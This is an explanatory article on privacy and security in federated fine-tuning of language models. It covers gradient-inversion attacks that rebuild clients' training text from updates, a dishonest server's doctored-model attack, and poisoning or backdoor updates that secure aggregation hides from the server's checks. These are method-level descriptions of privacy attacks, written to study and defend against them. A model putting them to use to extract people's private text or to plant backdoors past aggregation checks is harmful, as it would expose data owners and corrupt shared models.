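# Privacy and security in federated training of language models with open participation

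## Federated training of language models and who must be trusted

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each owner, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only an update, which is the resulting change in the model's parameters. A central server combines the updates into a new version of the shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method for use on phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). Text typed on phones is good training data for a language model (a neural network that predicts text), but it includes passwords and private messages that few people would want copied to a data centre. Hospitals have since used the method to train models on medical records, and banks have used it to train fraud detectors.

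Although the data stays with the clients, they must trust the server not to pry into what they send, and the server must trust them to send honest results.

### One round of federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a long survey of the field, divide a round into five steps. The server selects some clients and sends them the current parameters $w_t$ with a training program. Each client $k$ then runs gradient descent on its own data: it takes a small batch of examples, works out in which direction the parameters should move to reduce the prediction error, moves them a little and repeats. It ends with its own parameters $w_{t+1}^k$. The server collects the results, averages them and adopts the average as the new model:

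$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k\in S_t}\frac{n_k}{n}\,w_{t+1}^k \;=\; w_t+\sum_{k\in S_t}\frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k,\qquad \Delta_k=w_{t+1}^k-w_t$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of selected clients, $n_k$ is the number of training examples that client $k$ holds, $n$ is the total over the selected clients, and $\Delta_k$ is the client's update. If two clients are selected, one with 100 messages and the other with 300, their updates get weights of one quarter and three quarters. The server cannot see the messages, so it must also trust the clients to report these counts correctly.

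If each client takes only a single step on all its data, $\Delta_k$ is the gradient multiplied by a constant, and the method reduces to ordinary gradient descent spread over many machines. Letting clients take many steps before they report saves communication. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds this way than when clients exchanged gradients at every step. Averaging separately trained networks does not always work. In one of their tests, the average of two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random parameters performed badly. When both started from the same parameters, the average did better on the full training set than either network alone. Federated averaging gives all clients the same starting point in every round.

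### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Large language models are hard to train this way because every selected client has to receive, train and return the whole model. A model of seven billion parameters at two bytes each requires each client to transfer about 14 gigabytes in each direction per round. *Federated Large Language Models* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) concludes that most clients cannot take part in training such a model from scratch, and that federated work therefore concentrates on fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on more specialised data. Full fine-tuning changes every parameter, and the formula above applies to it unchanged. Researchers use it mostly as a baseline for methods that use fewer resources.

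The cheaper method that matters most here is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It freezes each large weight matrix $W_0$, of size $d\times k$, and adds a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W=W_0+BA,\qquad B\in\mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\quad A\in\mathbb{R}^{r\times k},\quad r\ll\min(d,k)$$

Clients train and send only $A$ and $B$. In *Towards Building the Federated GPT*, Zhang, Vahidian and colleagues (2023) applied this to the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model with $r=8$, which left 17.9 million parameters to train, or 0.26% of the total. At two bytes per parameter, each transfer is roughly 36 megabytes. They simulated 100 clients, each with its own slice of a public set of instructions and answers, and ran 20 rounds with five random clients in each. GPT-4 then graded answers to 20 new questions. The federated model scored 131.7 against 114.0 for the untuned model, and 130.7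 against 142.2 for a model trained on all the data in one place. Twenty questions graded by another language model are weak evidence, but it is unsurprising that federated training helped and that training on the pooled data helped more.

Averaging LoRA matrices has a flaw that full fine-tuning lacks. The server usually averages the $B$s and the $A$s separately, and the product of the averages is not the average of the products:

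$$\Big(\sum_k \tfrac{n_k}{n}B_k\Big)\Big(\sum_k \tfrac{n_k}{n}A_k\Big)\;\neq\;\sum_k \tfrac{n_k}{n}B_kA_k$$

Suppose the matrices are single numbers and two clients have equal weight, one with $B=A=1$ and the other with $B=A=3$. Their learned corrections, $BA$, are 1 and 9, which average 5. Averaging $B$ and $A$ separately gives 2 and 2, whose product is 4. *PreLort* (2026) explains that the gap comes from terms that pair one client's $B$ with another client's $A$. According to *CFLoRA* (2026), the gap compounds from round to round and slows convergence.

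Two methods address this error. *Federated LoRA Adaptation of BiomedCLIP Across Four International Chest X-Ray Cohorts* (2026) averages the products and then truncates the result to rank $r$, which loses information because an average of $N$ such products can have rank up to $Nr$. *FedEx-LoRA* (2024) keeps the separate averages and adds the leftover difference to the frozen weights, which makes the result exact. Both methods require the server to have either each client's pair of matrices or the full-size products, because the sum of the $A$s and the sum of the $B$s do not determine the sum of the products. This makes them harder to use when cryptography hides the individual pairs.

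### Phones, institutions and open networks

The amount of trust federated training requires depends on who the clients are. In the cross-device setting, they are phones or similar devices under one operator, who writes the software and chooses the participants. Avent and colleagues give a typical population of one million to ten billion devices, with 50 to 5,000 taking part in each round and 500 to 10,000 rounds in total. A given phone will probably take part only once, and 5% or more of the participating devices drop out in each round. Google's keyboard, Gboard, is the best-documented case. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports that by 2024 Google had trained more than thirty language models for Gboard, and that practical systems could then reliably train only models with millions of parameters, not billions.

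Google has since moved away from the scheme described above. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which phones upload encrypted training data to protected hardware on the server side, where the training happens. Google still calls this federated learning, under a newer definition that requires clients to have control over their data but no longer requires the data to stay on the device.

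The second setting, cross-silo, has between two and about a hundred clients, typically hospitals, banks or other companies that want a joint model but cannot share their records. The clients know each other's identities, and most take part in every round. Avent and colleagues observe that a single saboteur may be insignificant among millions of phones but could have an enormous effect in this setting. But the partners can sign contracts and know whom to hold responsible.

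Nobody vets the clients in an open network. Anyone may join, leave and return under another name, so one person can pose as many participants (a Sybil attack). Clients contribute in two ways. Some, such as a clinic or an individual, bring private data that the model can learn from. Others bring computing power, using their own graphics processors to train on public text that the network assigns to them. A client that brings only computing power has no training data to hide, but it can still sabotage the model.

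### Who might misbehave

Security analysis starts from a list of adversaries and what each can do. Four of them recur in federated learning:

- A curious server follows the protocol but tries to learn about the clients' data from the messages it receives. Researchers call such a party honest-but-curious. Daly, Eichner and colleagues have in mind an intruder who can store and study everything that reaches the server but cannot change the code running on it.
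- A curious client does its training properly and studies the successive versions of the shared model for traces of other people's data. It sees only the rounds in which it takes part.
- A malicious client may send anything at all. It can train on doctored data, or skip the training and compute whatever update would do the most damage. Theoretical papers call it Byzantine.
- A dishonest server departs from the protocol. It may skip a protection that it promised to apply or tamper with the model itself.

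These parties can also collude. *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025), which proposes a protocol for hiding updates, accounts for users who work with one another and with the server to expose someone else's model. Open participation makes this easy because a dishonest server can enrol its own clients. Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Federated Computations*, list this exposure to Sybil attacks among the weaknesses of cryptographic methods for combining updates. Unvetted membership is therefore a problem for privacy as well as model quality.

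### Attacks, defences and the meaning of differential privacy

Poisoning means corrupting a model through chosen training data or chosen updates. The attacker may want to make the model worse in general, or to plant a backdoor, which is bad behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker chooses. Choosing the update directly gives the attacker at least as much power as choosing the data, because the attacker can send any update that doctored data would produce.

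Two of the main defences work when the server combines the updates. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the updates. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule, such as the median, that limits the effect of a minority of bad updates. If nine clients send the value 1 and a tenth client sends 91, the average is 10 but the median is still 1.

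Differential privacy concerns what the finished model, or any other published result, gives away. The idea is to add enough random noise that nobody could tell from the result whether a particular contribution was in the data. Formally, a randomised procedure $\mathcal{A}$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every two neighbouring datasets $D$ and $D'$ and every set $S$ of possible results,

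$$P(\mathcal{A}(D)\in S)\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,P(\mathcal{A}(D')\in S)+\delta$$

Small values mean strong protection. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0$, no result can be more than about 1.11 times as likely with the contribution as without it. The term $\delta$ is a small allowance for outcomes that break this limit. The Gboard models of 2024 had $\delta=10^{-10}$ and values of $\varepsilon$ from 0.994 to 13.69, which allow factors of about 2.7 to 880,000. The highest value gives a very weak formal guarantee, though real attacks may achieve far less than the worst case. The guarantee also depended on Google's server adding the noise honestly.

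The definition of "neighbouring" datasets determines what the guarantee protects. If $D$ and $D'$ differ by one record, it covers one record, such as a single message; if they differ by all the records of one client, it covers everything that client contributed. A per-record guarantee gives little protection to someone who mentions an illness in 500 messages, because with $\delta=0$, a guarantee of $\varepsilon=1$ per record weakens to $\varepsilon=500$ for the 500 together. On phones, a client is usually one person, so protecting the client is the natural choice. A hospital is a single client with thousands of patients, so people may want a guarantee for each patient instead, though this leaves facts about the hospital as a whole exposed.

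### Why privacy and security pull against each other

A company that trains on its own dataset can search it for planted examples, but a federated server does not have the training data. The server can test the combined model, but a test will reveal a backdoor only if it happens to include the triggering input. Its main evidence of an attack is therefore the size and direction of each update and its distance from the others.

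That same update leaks the client's data. McMahan and colleagues gave the simplest case in a footnote to the original paper. If a model takes word counts as its input, the gradient is non-zero only for words that occur in the client's text, so anyone who reads the gradient can list the words the person typed. They thought denser networks would be harder to attack, though still not safe. Later attacks have recovered passages of text from the updates of modern language models.

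So a server that can inspect each update for sabotage can also look for private information in it, but hiding the updates from the server makes it easy to deceive. In the example with ten clients, secure aggregation would show the server only the total, 100. The server might notice that the total is unusual, but it could not tell which client was responsible or compute the median, which requires the ten separate values. An attacker who sent 3 instead of 91 would probably go unnoticed. Avent and colleagues describe this tension and some partial solutions, such as attaching to each hidden update a proof that its size is within a limit. Such proofs required substantial resources when they wrote, and an update within the limit can still be harmful.

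Even if the server could see every update, it could not reliably tell attackers from honest clients, because honest clients also differ from one another. A person who writes in a rare language, or a clinic with unusual patients, will send an update far from the rest, as an attacker might. A filter strict enough to stop the attacker may also reject updates from the clients whose data the model most lacks.

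The conflict between privacy and verification largely disappears for clients that contribute only computing power. They train on public text, so the network can publish every update and have someone else repeat the calculation to check it. This check is impossible when clients train on private data, because nobody else holds that data. Known institutions can partly make up for the missing evidence with contracts, but an open network of clients with private data cannot.

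## What a client's update reveals about its data

Reconstructing a client's training data from its update is called gradient inversion. The server can attempt this without access to the client's device because it has the model and knows how training turns text into a gradient. It can therefore search for text that would have produced the gradient it received.

In the earliest attacks, from 2019, the attacker starts with random dummy data, computes its gradient, and repeatedly adjusts the data to bring that gradient closer to the real one. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (Feng, Chegne and colleagues, 2024) explains why this works better on images than on text. The attacker can adjust a pixel gradually, but text consists of tokens (words and fragments of words), and there is nothing halfway between two tokens. Early attacks on text often recovered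 the right words but not their order. Later ones do much better because they exploit the structure of the transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models.

### How text ends up in a gradient

A transformer starts by looking up each token in an embedding matrix, which has one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The length of a row is the model's hidden dimension, $d$. It is 768 in Pythia-160M, a small research model, and 4,096 in the larger GPT-J-6B. The lookup gives the row for token $v$ the gradient

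$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial E_v}=\sum_{i:\,s_i=v}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial e_i}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss, $s_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $e_i$ is its embedding there. If the word "biopsy" never occurs in the client's text, the sum for "biopsy" has no terms and the row is zero. The non-zero rows therefore list the tokens the client used, though not their order. This is the word-count leak that McMahan and colleagues described in 2016, in a modern network.

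The list of tokens contains more false entries in models that use the same matrix to read tokens and to predict them, such as GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Prediction assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, so almost every row receives some gradient. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*, measured the difference on the combined gradient of 128 short sentences from film reviews. For Pythia-160M, which has separate matrices, the list contained 866 of the 921 distinct tokens and no false ones. For GPT-2, it contained 875 of 906, but about four in five of the tokens on the list were wrong. Freezing the embedding matrix, as LoRA normally does, removes this leak.

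Attention layers, which let a model combine information from different positions in a text, leak in another way. Each one multiplies the tokens' vectors by several weight matrices, including a "query" matrix $W_Q$. Let $Z$ be a matrix with one row for each of the $T$ tokens in the batch. Then $Q=ZW_Q$, and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_Q}=Z^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial Q}$$

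so every column of the gradient is a weighted sum of the tokens' vectors. DAGER, an attack that Petrov and colleagues published in 2024, uses this to test guesses. Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, restate its central theorem: if $T<d$ and $\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial Q$ has full rank $T$, the columns of the gradient span exactly the same space as the tokens' vectors. The attacker computes the vector $z$ of a candidate token and measures its distance from that space,

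$$\mathcal{D}(z,P)=\lVert z-zP^{\top}\rVert_2$$

where $P$ is the projection onto the space. A token from the batch has a distance of zero, apart from rounding error.

If $d=3$ and the batch has two tokens, their vectors span a plane. The vectors of most other tokens in the vocabulary lie off this plane, so the attacker can rule those tokens out. DAGER applies this test to single tokens at the first layer and to longer strings at the second, where a token's vector also depends on the tokens before it. This dependence allows the attacker to recover the order of the words.

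The test fails once the batch holds about as many tokens as the model has hidden dimensions. In the example, a third token whose vector points out of the plane makes the vectors span the whole space, so every word in the vocabulary passes. For Pythia-160M, 48 sentences of 16 tokens reach this limit.

DAGER reaches its limit much sooner with LoRA updates. Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) point out in *MineGrad* that the number of tokens must be no larger than the LoRA rank $r$, usually between 1 and 64. DAGER also fails for a different reason here. The gradient has only $r$ columns, too few to span the vectors of a longer text, so even the right tokens fail the test. At the rank of 8 that Zhang and colleagues used for LLaMA, a nine-token sentence is already too long.

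### Larger batches and noisier gradients

Two attacks from 2026 extend what an honest-but-curious server can recover from a single client's update when the client fine-tunes the full model.

Li and Li (2026), in *SOMP*, deal with batches of many texts. Attention layers consist of several parallel heads, each with its own slice of the gradient. Li and Li score every candidate token against the slices separately, which cuts the vocabulary to a pool of at most a few thousand tokens, and assemble candidate sentences from this pool. They then treat the client's gradient as a weighted sum of the gradients of a few candidates:

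$$g_{\text{mix}}\approx\sum_{i\in S}\alpha_i\,g_i$$

The algorithm picks the candidate sentence whose gradient best matches the unexplained part of the update, refits the weights, and subtracts the part now explained. It repeats this until it has as many sentences as the batch. Li and Li found that removing this procedure reduced performance more than removing any other part.

One test of the SOMP attack used GPT-J-6B and film reviews of up to 512 tokens. For a batch of 16 reviews, SOMP scored 76.4 out of 100 for overlap with the true text, compared with 31.6 for DAGER. DAGER did nearly as well as SOMP on a single long review, so the difficulty comes more from mixing several texts together than from length. For batches of four and eight, the paper reports identical scores in its main text and appendix even though the two use different overlap measures, so the gap between the methods is more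 informative than the exact values.

DAGER accepts or rejects each token by a strict threshold, so even a tiny disturbance makes it reject the correct tokens. TIGER is designed to handle this noise. Kalikman and colleagues start from random embeddings, gradually move them closer to the spaces found in the first 15 layers, and look up the nearest real tokens only at the end. They attacked Gemma-3-4B-IT, a four-billion-parameter model from Google, using Wikipedia passages cut to 16 tokens, and added random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in the gradient. The scores below measure single-token overlap (ROUGE-1), where 100 is a perfect match.

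| Noise $\sigma$ | DAGER, 1 passage | TIGER, 1 passage | DAGER, 8 passages | TIGER, 8 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 98.8 | 85.8 | 92.2 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.0 | 97.4 | 0.0 | 83.9 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.0 | 94.1 | 0.0 | 27.8 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 0.0 | 71.1 | 0.0 | 19.4 |

The smallest amount of noise would have looked like a complete defence if DAGER had been the only attack tested. Rounding the gradients to a common 16-bit format similarly reduced DAGER's score to zero but lowered TIGER's only from 99.1 to 94.5 with four passages.

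The results are less alarming for larger batches. TIGER relies on the same geometry as DAGER, so it too loses its signal as the number of tokens approaches the hidden dimension. Kalikman and colleagues found that fine-tuning accuracy hardly suffered until $\sigma$ exceeded $10^{-2}$, ten times the strongest noise they tried against the attack, so an operator could add more noise than they tested with little loss of accuracy. They also assumed that the attacker knows the number and length of the client's texts.

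Models that read a whole text at once, instead of from left to right, were harder to attack. Without noise, TIGER scored 60.3 on EmbeddingGemma-300M for a batch of 16 short passages. With noise of $\sigma=10^{-5}$, its score dropped to 22.3, no better than that of LAMP, an attack from 2022.

### What a dishonest server can extract from LoRA

Sami and colleagues get around the low rank of LoRA updates by assuming a more powerful server. In their attack, MineGrad, the server sends clients a doctored base model and doctored LoRA matrices.

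Each number in a gradient normally mixes contributions from many tokens, but the server can alter the model to keep them largely separate. It changes the position encodings, the vectors that mark each token's place in the text, so that each position has very large values in two coordinates of its own. It also sets the attention layers to pass tokens through without mixing them, and chooses the LoRA matrix $A$ so that each column of the gradient of $B$ depends mainly on the token at one position. The server can then calculate that token's embedding with simple arithmetic.

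One matrix of rank $r$ reveals at most $r$ tokens this way, but a transformer has many layers, and the server can use each one to recover tokens from different positions. With RoBERTa-base, rank 4 and texts of 16 tokens, Sami and colleagues used four layers and reconstructed the texts almost perfectly on all five datasets. For batches of 64 texts, they recovered between 42% and 52% of the tokens. A low rank does not protect against this server, since attacking several layers at rank 2 worked as well as attacking a single layer at rank 16.

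MineGrad makes the model useless for its actual task. Sami and colleagues argue that clients may not notice, because training often runs in the background and the attack needs only one round. But a client could detect the attack by comparing the base model with a publicly released copy, which is much easier than detecting a server that only reads what it receives.

The experiment does not show how much an ordinary LoRA update leaks to an honest-but-curious server. The same paper's comparison with DAGER is closer to that case. DAGER's reconstructions became much worse once the rank fell below the text length of 16 tokens, so a small-rank update from a normal batch seems hard to invert with DAGER. This is somewhat reassuring for federated LoRA, but it does not rule out leakage through other attacks.

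### How one client can read another's text

Every client in federated training sees the result of averaging. Shrikanth and colleagues showed that a client that follows the protocol can recover other clients' sentences word for word from that result alone.

Suppose $c$ clients each send a gradient $G^{(j)}$ computed on their own data, and the server averages them and takes one step with learning rate $\eta$:

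$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta G,\qquad G=\frac{1}{c}\sum_{j=1}^{c}G^{(j)}$$

A client that has the model from before and after the round can compute $G=(\theta_t-\theta_{t+1})/\eta$. It knows its own gradient, $G_{\text{adv}}$, and can subtract it:

$$R=\frac{cG-G_{\text{adv}}}{c-1}$$

$R$ is the average gradient of all the other clients. If the attacker's gradient is the number 2 and two other clients send 4 and 9, the public average is 5, and $R$ is $(3 \times 5 - 2)/2 = 6.5$, the average of 4 and 9. With only two clients in the round, $R$ is the other client's gradient. In a larger round, an attacker who runs many fake clients can come close to isolating one client's gradient.

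The remaining average usually contains too many tokens for DAGER. Four clients with 32 sentences each, at 16 tokens per sentence, contribute 2,048 tokens in total, about 2.7 times the hidden dimension of Pythia-160M. Shrikanth and colleagues overcome this limit by removing sentences from the average one at a time.

The attack begins with the list of tokens recovered from the embedding rows. The gradient of the output matrix then gives evidence about word order, because the row for each token contains a sum of the model's internal states just before that token appeared. The attack combines this evidence with the model's estimate of which text is fluent to produce candidate sentences. Most candidates are wrong, so the attack then checks them. A sentence that was in the data contributes to the gradients of all its tokens at the same scale. The attack therefore accepts a candidate only if at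 least three of its distinct tokens, including one near the end of the sentence, match the observed gradients at nearly the same scale.

Finally, the attack computes the gradient of every accepted sentence, subtracts it from $R$ and repeats the search on the remainder. This reveals sentences that the others had masked. In a test with 128 film-review sentences from four clients, the first pass found 51, and seven more passes that each found new sentences brought the total to 100, or 78.1%, with no false recoveries. Recovery still has a limit, though a higher one. Part of the method uses the model's first feed-forward layer, which is wider than the hidden dimension, and the limit there depends on the number of distinct tokens, so repeated tokens count only once.

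Shrikanth and colleagues report recovering up to 80.2% of sentences exactly from aggregates with up to four times as many tokens as the hidden dimension. From one averaged update over 128 sentences of Enron emails, a public research collection, they recovered names with phone numbers, a street address and a remark about a doctor's appointment. Batches totalling 1,024 tokens took only 11 to 19 minutes on a single graphics processor. The averaged update has no labels linking text to clients, but text like this may still identify its author.

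The attack uses only the average that all clients receive, so hiding individual updates from the server would not stop it. In an open network, anyone can get that average by joining.

The comparison with earlier attacks somewhat overstates the new attack's advantage. DAGER, SOMP and a 2022 attack called FILM recovered no sentence exactly in any of the tests, even below the limit up to which DAGER normally works. This is partly because DAGER cannot recover the last token of a sentence when a model is trained to predict the next token, and an exact-match score gives no credit for an incomplete sentence. Shrikanth and colleagues also had to rebuild SOMP from its description, without the original code. Their attack still scored higher in almost all settings on measures that credit partial recovery.

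Precision was perfect only for short texts. With emails truncated to 64 tokens, 80% of the accepted sentences were correct, and at 96 tokens about two thirds were.

The attack also depends on three conditions:

- The clients fine-tune the full model. The attack uses the gradients of the embedding, output and feed-forward matrices, which ordinary LoRA clients do not send.
- The server takes a plain average of gradients. Weighting clients by the size of their datasets made no real difference (101 sentences recovered instead of 100). Replacing the plain step with Adam, a common optimiser that rescales every parameter's step, reduced recovery to zero. Shrikanth and colleagues caution that an attack designed for Adam might still work.
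- The attention and feed-forward parts of each layer read the same input side by side, as in Pythia and GPT-J. The attacker can then compute the first feed-forward layer's response to a token without knowing the surrounding text.

GPT-2 and Mistral-7B do not meet the last condition, because their feed-forward layers read the output of the attention layers. Across twelve tests on GPT-2, a reduced version of the attack recovered 38 sentences exactly and produced 19 wrong ones, but it recovered nothing in the tests with 8,192 tokens. On Mistral-7B it recovered seven of 32 very short sentences. The full attack has therefore succeeded mainly on older research models and on a kind of fine-tuning that few clients could run on a large model. It is a more realistic threat to hospitals that fully fine-tune a small model together.

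### Local steps, large batches and noise

Most of these experiments use a single gradient, whereas clients in federated averaging usually take many steps before they send an update. In two studies, the extra steps did little to prevent recovery of the data. Li and Li gave the server only the total change in GPT-2's parameters after 2 to 20 passes over a client's data, and their overlap score fell from 99.1 after two passes to 95.7 after 20. Shrikanth and colleagues saw no change in recovery across 20 combinations of step counts and learning rates. A likely explanation is that fine-tuning uses small steps. If the parameters hardly move during local training, the gradients at the different steps are nearly the same, and the total is close to a multiple of one gradient. Li and Li's score after ten passes rose to 99.8 when they used a tenth of the learning rate, which fits this explanation. Larger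 steps might hide more, but local training is not a reliable protection.

Averaging over more text protects better, at least against exact recovery. On Pythia-160M, Shrikanth and colleagues recovered 100 of 128 film-review sentences but only 42 of 512 when the aggregate grew to 8,192 tokens, more than ten times the hidden dimension. A training round across hundreds or thousands of phones would usually aggregate far more text than that. The protection is much weaker when a few institutions train together. If the server sees each update separately, the protection depends only on how much text one client used. Li and Li still recovered meaningful fragments from batches of 128 long reviews.

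Critics had also objected that earlier attacks were tested under artificial conditions. Researchers often let the attacker know the exact length of each text and switched off dropout, a standard training technique that randomly disables parts of the network and so disturbs the gradient. Feng and colleagues removed both advantages and froze the embedding layer. Their attack, GRAB, jointly estimates the text and which parts of the network dropout disabled. It recovered up to 92.9% of the training data under the usual test conditions. Under the more realistic ones, its recovery rate was up to 48.5% higher than that of the best earlier attack.

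These are best-case results for BERT-type models trained to classify text. When Li and Li ran their own version of GRAB on GPT-J-6B, it scored 24.3 for a batch of 16 short sentences and 8.6 for four long reviews. The models and scores differ too much for a direct comparison, but GRAB's success on BERT evidently does not carry over to every language model. More generally, GRAB's results show that dropout and frozen embeddings do not make a client safe.

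Noise that defeats one attack may not stop another. DAGER failed completely at noise levels where TIGER later recovered most of a passage. Every level of noise that Shrikanth and colleagues tried reduced their exact recoveries to zero, while clipping, which limits the overall size of a gradient, had no effect. Li and Li's score for a single text fell from 78.1 at $\sigma=10^{-5}$ to 9.6 at $5\times10^{-4}$. These results show only that these attacks are fragile under noise. None of the experiments tested a full differential privacy scheme, whose guarantee would hold against future attacks too.

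### Text that remains in the finished model

Attackers can obtain training text from the finished model as well as from updates. Language models memorise some of the passages they train on, and an attacker can sometimes recover them by generating large amounts of text from the model. Anyone with access to the model can try this, even if they took no part in the training. Sami and colleagues list such data extraction as a separate risk and consider gradient inversion especially dangerous because the attacker needs no prior knowledge of the text.

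An attacker can also combine what the gradient leaks with what the model has memorised. FILM recovers a client's tokens from the gradient, then uses the model's memorised training text to arrange them into sentences. Shrikanth and colleagues ran it on models that had not yet trained on the private data, and they note that their test therefore misses this advantage. A model late in training has seen the same records many times, so it may help the attacker more than the fresh models used in most experiments. Encrypting the updates does not hide what the model has memorised, because the clients and eventual users receive the model unencrypted.

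## How secure aggregation works and what it stops the server from checking

Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the updates. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) presents the best-known protocol, which came from Google and was designed for phones. Phones can communicate with each other only through the server and often drop out in the middle of a round.

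The protocol has every pair of clients agree on a secret random number, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel out when the server adds up all the messages.

### A worked example

Suppose three clients each have a single number as their update, and client 3 is an attacker. They calculate modulo 100, so they keep only the last two digits and count $-10$ as 90. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask $s_{12}=31$, clients 1 and 3 share $s_{13}=12$, and clients 2 and 3 share $s_{23}=45$. In each pair, the lower-numbered client adds the mask.

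| Client | Input | Calculation | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 + 31 + 12 | 47 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 − 31 + 45 | 21 |
| 3 (attacker) | 60 | 60 − 12 − 45 | 3 |

The server adds the messages 47, 21 and 3 and gets 71, which is also the sum of the inputs 4, 7 and 60. It learns nothing else about the inputs, because any three that add up to 71 could have produced the same messages with different masks. The attacker's input of 60 is by far the largest, but its message of 3 is the smallest.

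### The full protocol

Real updates contain thousands or millions of numbers, which the clients first round to whole numbers. Exchanging masks of that length with every other client would take too much data. Each pair therefore agrees only on a short random seed, and both clients expand it into the same long mask with a pseudorandom generator (PRG). The protocol has five steps:

1. Key agreement. Each client $u$ picks a secret key $a_u$ and publishes $g^{a_u}$, where $g$ is a public number in a suitable mathematical group. Clients $u$ and $v$ can then both compute $g^{a_u a_v}$, from which they derive their shared seed $s_{u,v}$. The server passes on the public keys but cannot work out the seed from them. A second pair of keys lets the clients send each other encrypted messages through the server.
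2. Secret sharing. Each client picks another random seed, $b_u$, for a personal mask. It splits both $b_u$ and its secret key $a_u$ into shares, one for each client, and sends them out encrypted. Any $t$ shares are enough to rebuild a secret, but fewer than $t$ reveal nothing about it.
3. Masking. Each client adds all its masks to its update $x_u$ and sends the result to the server.
4. Consistency check. The server tells the clients whose messages have arrived. They sign this list, and the server passes the signatures around, so that it cannot give different clients different lists.
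5. Unmasking. For each client on the list, the others send the server their shares of its personal seed. For each client that dropped out, they send their shares of its secret key. The server rebuilds the remaining masks and subtracts them.

The masked message in the third step is

$$y_u=x_u+\mathrm{PRG}(b_u)+\sum_{v>u}\mathrm{PRG}(s_{u,v})-\sum_{v<u}\mathrm{PRG}(s_{v,u})\pmod R$$

where $R$ is the number at which the arithmetic wraps around, 100 in the example.

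The secret shares are points on a curve. To share the number 5 with a threshold of $t=2$, a client could choose the line $5+3x$ and give the others its values at $x=1$, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. Any two of these points determine the line and therefore its value at $x=0$, which is the secret 5. A single point doesn't reveal the secret, because lines through it can have any value at $x=0$. The real protocol does the same with modular arithmetic and uses curves of higher degree for larger thresholds.

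*Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the work, explains why the clients also need personal masks. Suppose client 1's message is late. The server has only the messages 21 and 3, which add up to 24, although the inputs of clients 2 and 3 add up to 67. The missing 43 is the sum of the masks they share with client 1. Clients 2 and 3 help the server rebuild client 1's secret key, and the server corrects the total. But if client 1's message of 47 then arrives, the server can subtract 43 and read the private input, 4. This can happen even if the server is honest.

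With a personal mask of 35, client 1's late message would be 82. Subtracting 43 leaves 39, which does not reveal the input to anyone who doesn't know the personal mask. Honest clients never release shares of both secrets for the same client, so one mask always remains.

A lying server might still try to collect both secrets by telling some clients that client 1 dropped out and others that it did not. With ten clients and a threshold of five, it could get five signatures on each list. With a threshold of six, it would need twelve signatures, but each honest client signs only once. Clients who collude with the server can sign both lists, so the threshold must then exceed two thirds of the group. For 300 clients, Bonawitz and colleagues' formula gives a threshold of 201, which protects against up to 99 colluding clients and ensures the sum includes at least 102 honest clients.

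Most of the computing time goes to expanding seeds into masks. In a single-threaded prototype with 500 clients and updates of 100,000 numbers, the server needed about 2 seconds when no clients dropped out but 143 seconds when 30% did, because it had to rebuild the masks that each missing client shared with every remaining one. This time grows in proportion to the length of the update. At the speed measured with 30% dropout, the LoRA updates of Zhang and colleagues, with 17.9 million parameters, would have taken about seven hours per round.

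Later protocols are much more efficient. *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* reduced each client's overhead, which grows far more slowly than the number of clients. In *OPA* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2024), each client sends a single message, and a small, randomly chosen committee of clients helps with the unmasking. The server's computation took 0.31 seconds with 1,000 clients. The protocol requires that fewer than a third of the committee be dishonest or drop out, which is hard to ensure where one person can join under many names.

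### What the server loses

The masks hide a malicious client's input as well as the honest ones. In the example, honest inputs must lie between 0 and 33, because the sum of three larger numbers could pass 99 and wrap around. The attacker's 60 breaks this rule, but the protocol does not check inputs, as Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledged. They expected the server to detect an obviously malformed total and repeat the round with other clients, but warned that it might miss a client who sends, say, double its real values. At the time, a cryptographic proof that an input is in range would have required more resources than the entire protocol, though more efficient proofs now exist.

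If the server could see the inputs 4, 7 and 60, it could respond to the attack in several ways. With only the total, it loses them all:

- It cannot look for outliers or compute a median.
- It cannot tell who is responsible, even if it notices that 71 is unusually high.
- It cannot ban the culprit. It could exclude all three clients, but two of them are honest.
- It cannot remove the attacker's contribution afterwards, because it does not know that it should subtract 60. It has to discard the whole round. If it discovers the attack many rounds later, it may have to return to an old copy of the model and lose everything learned since.

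The server could try to find the culprit by requesting a second total without client 3. If clients 1 and 2 submitted the same updates again, the new total would be 11, and the difference from 71 would reveal client 3's input exactly. The same method would expose an honest client's update, so the protocol cannot safely allow it.

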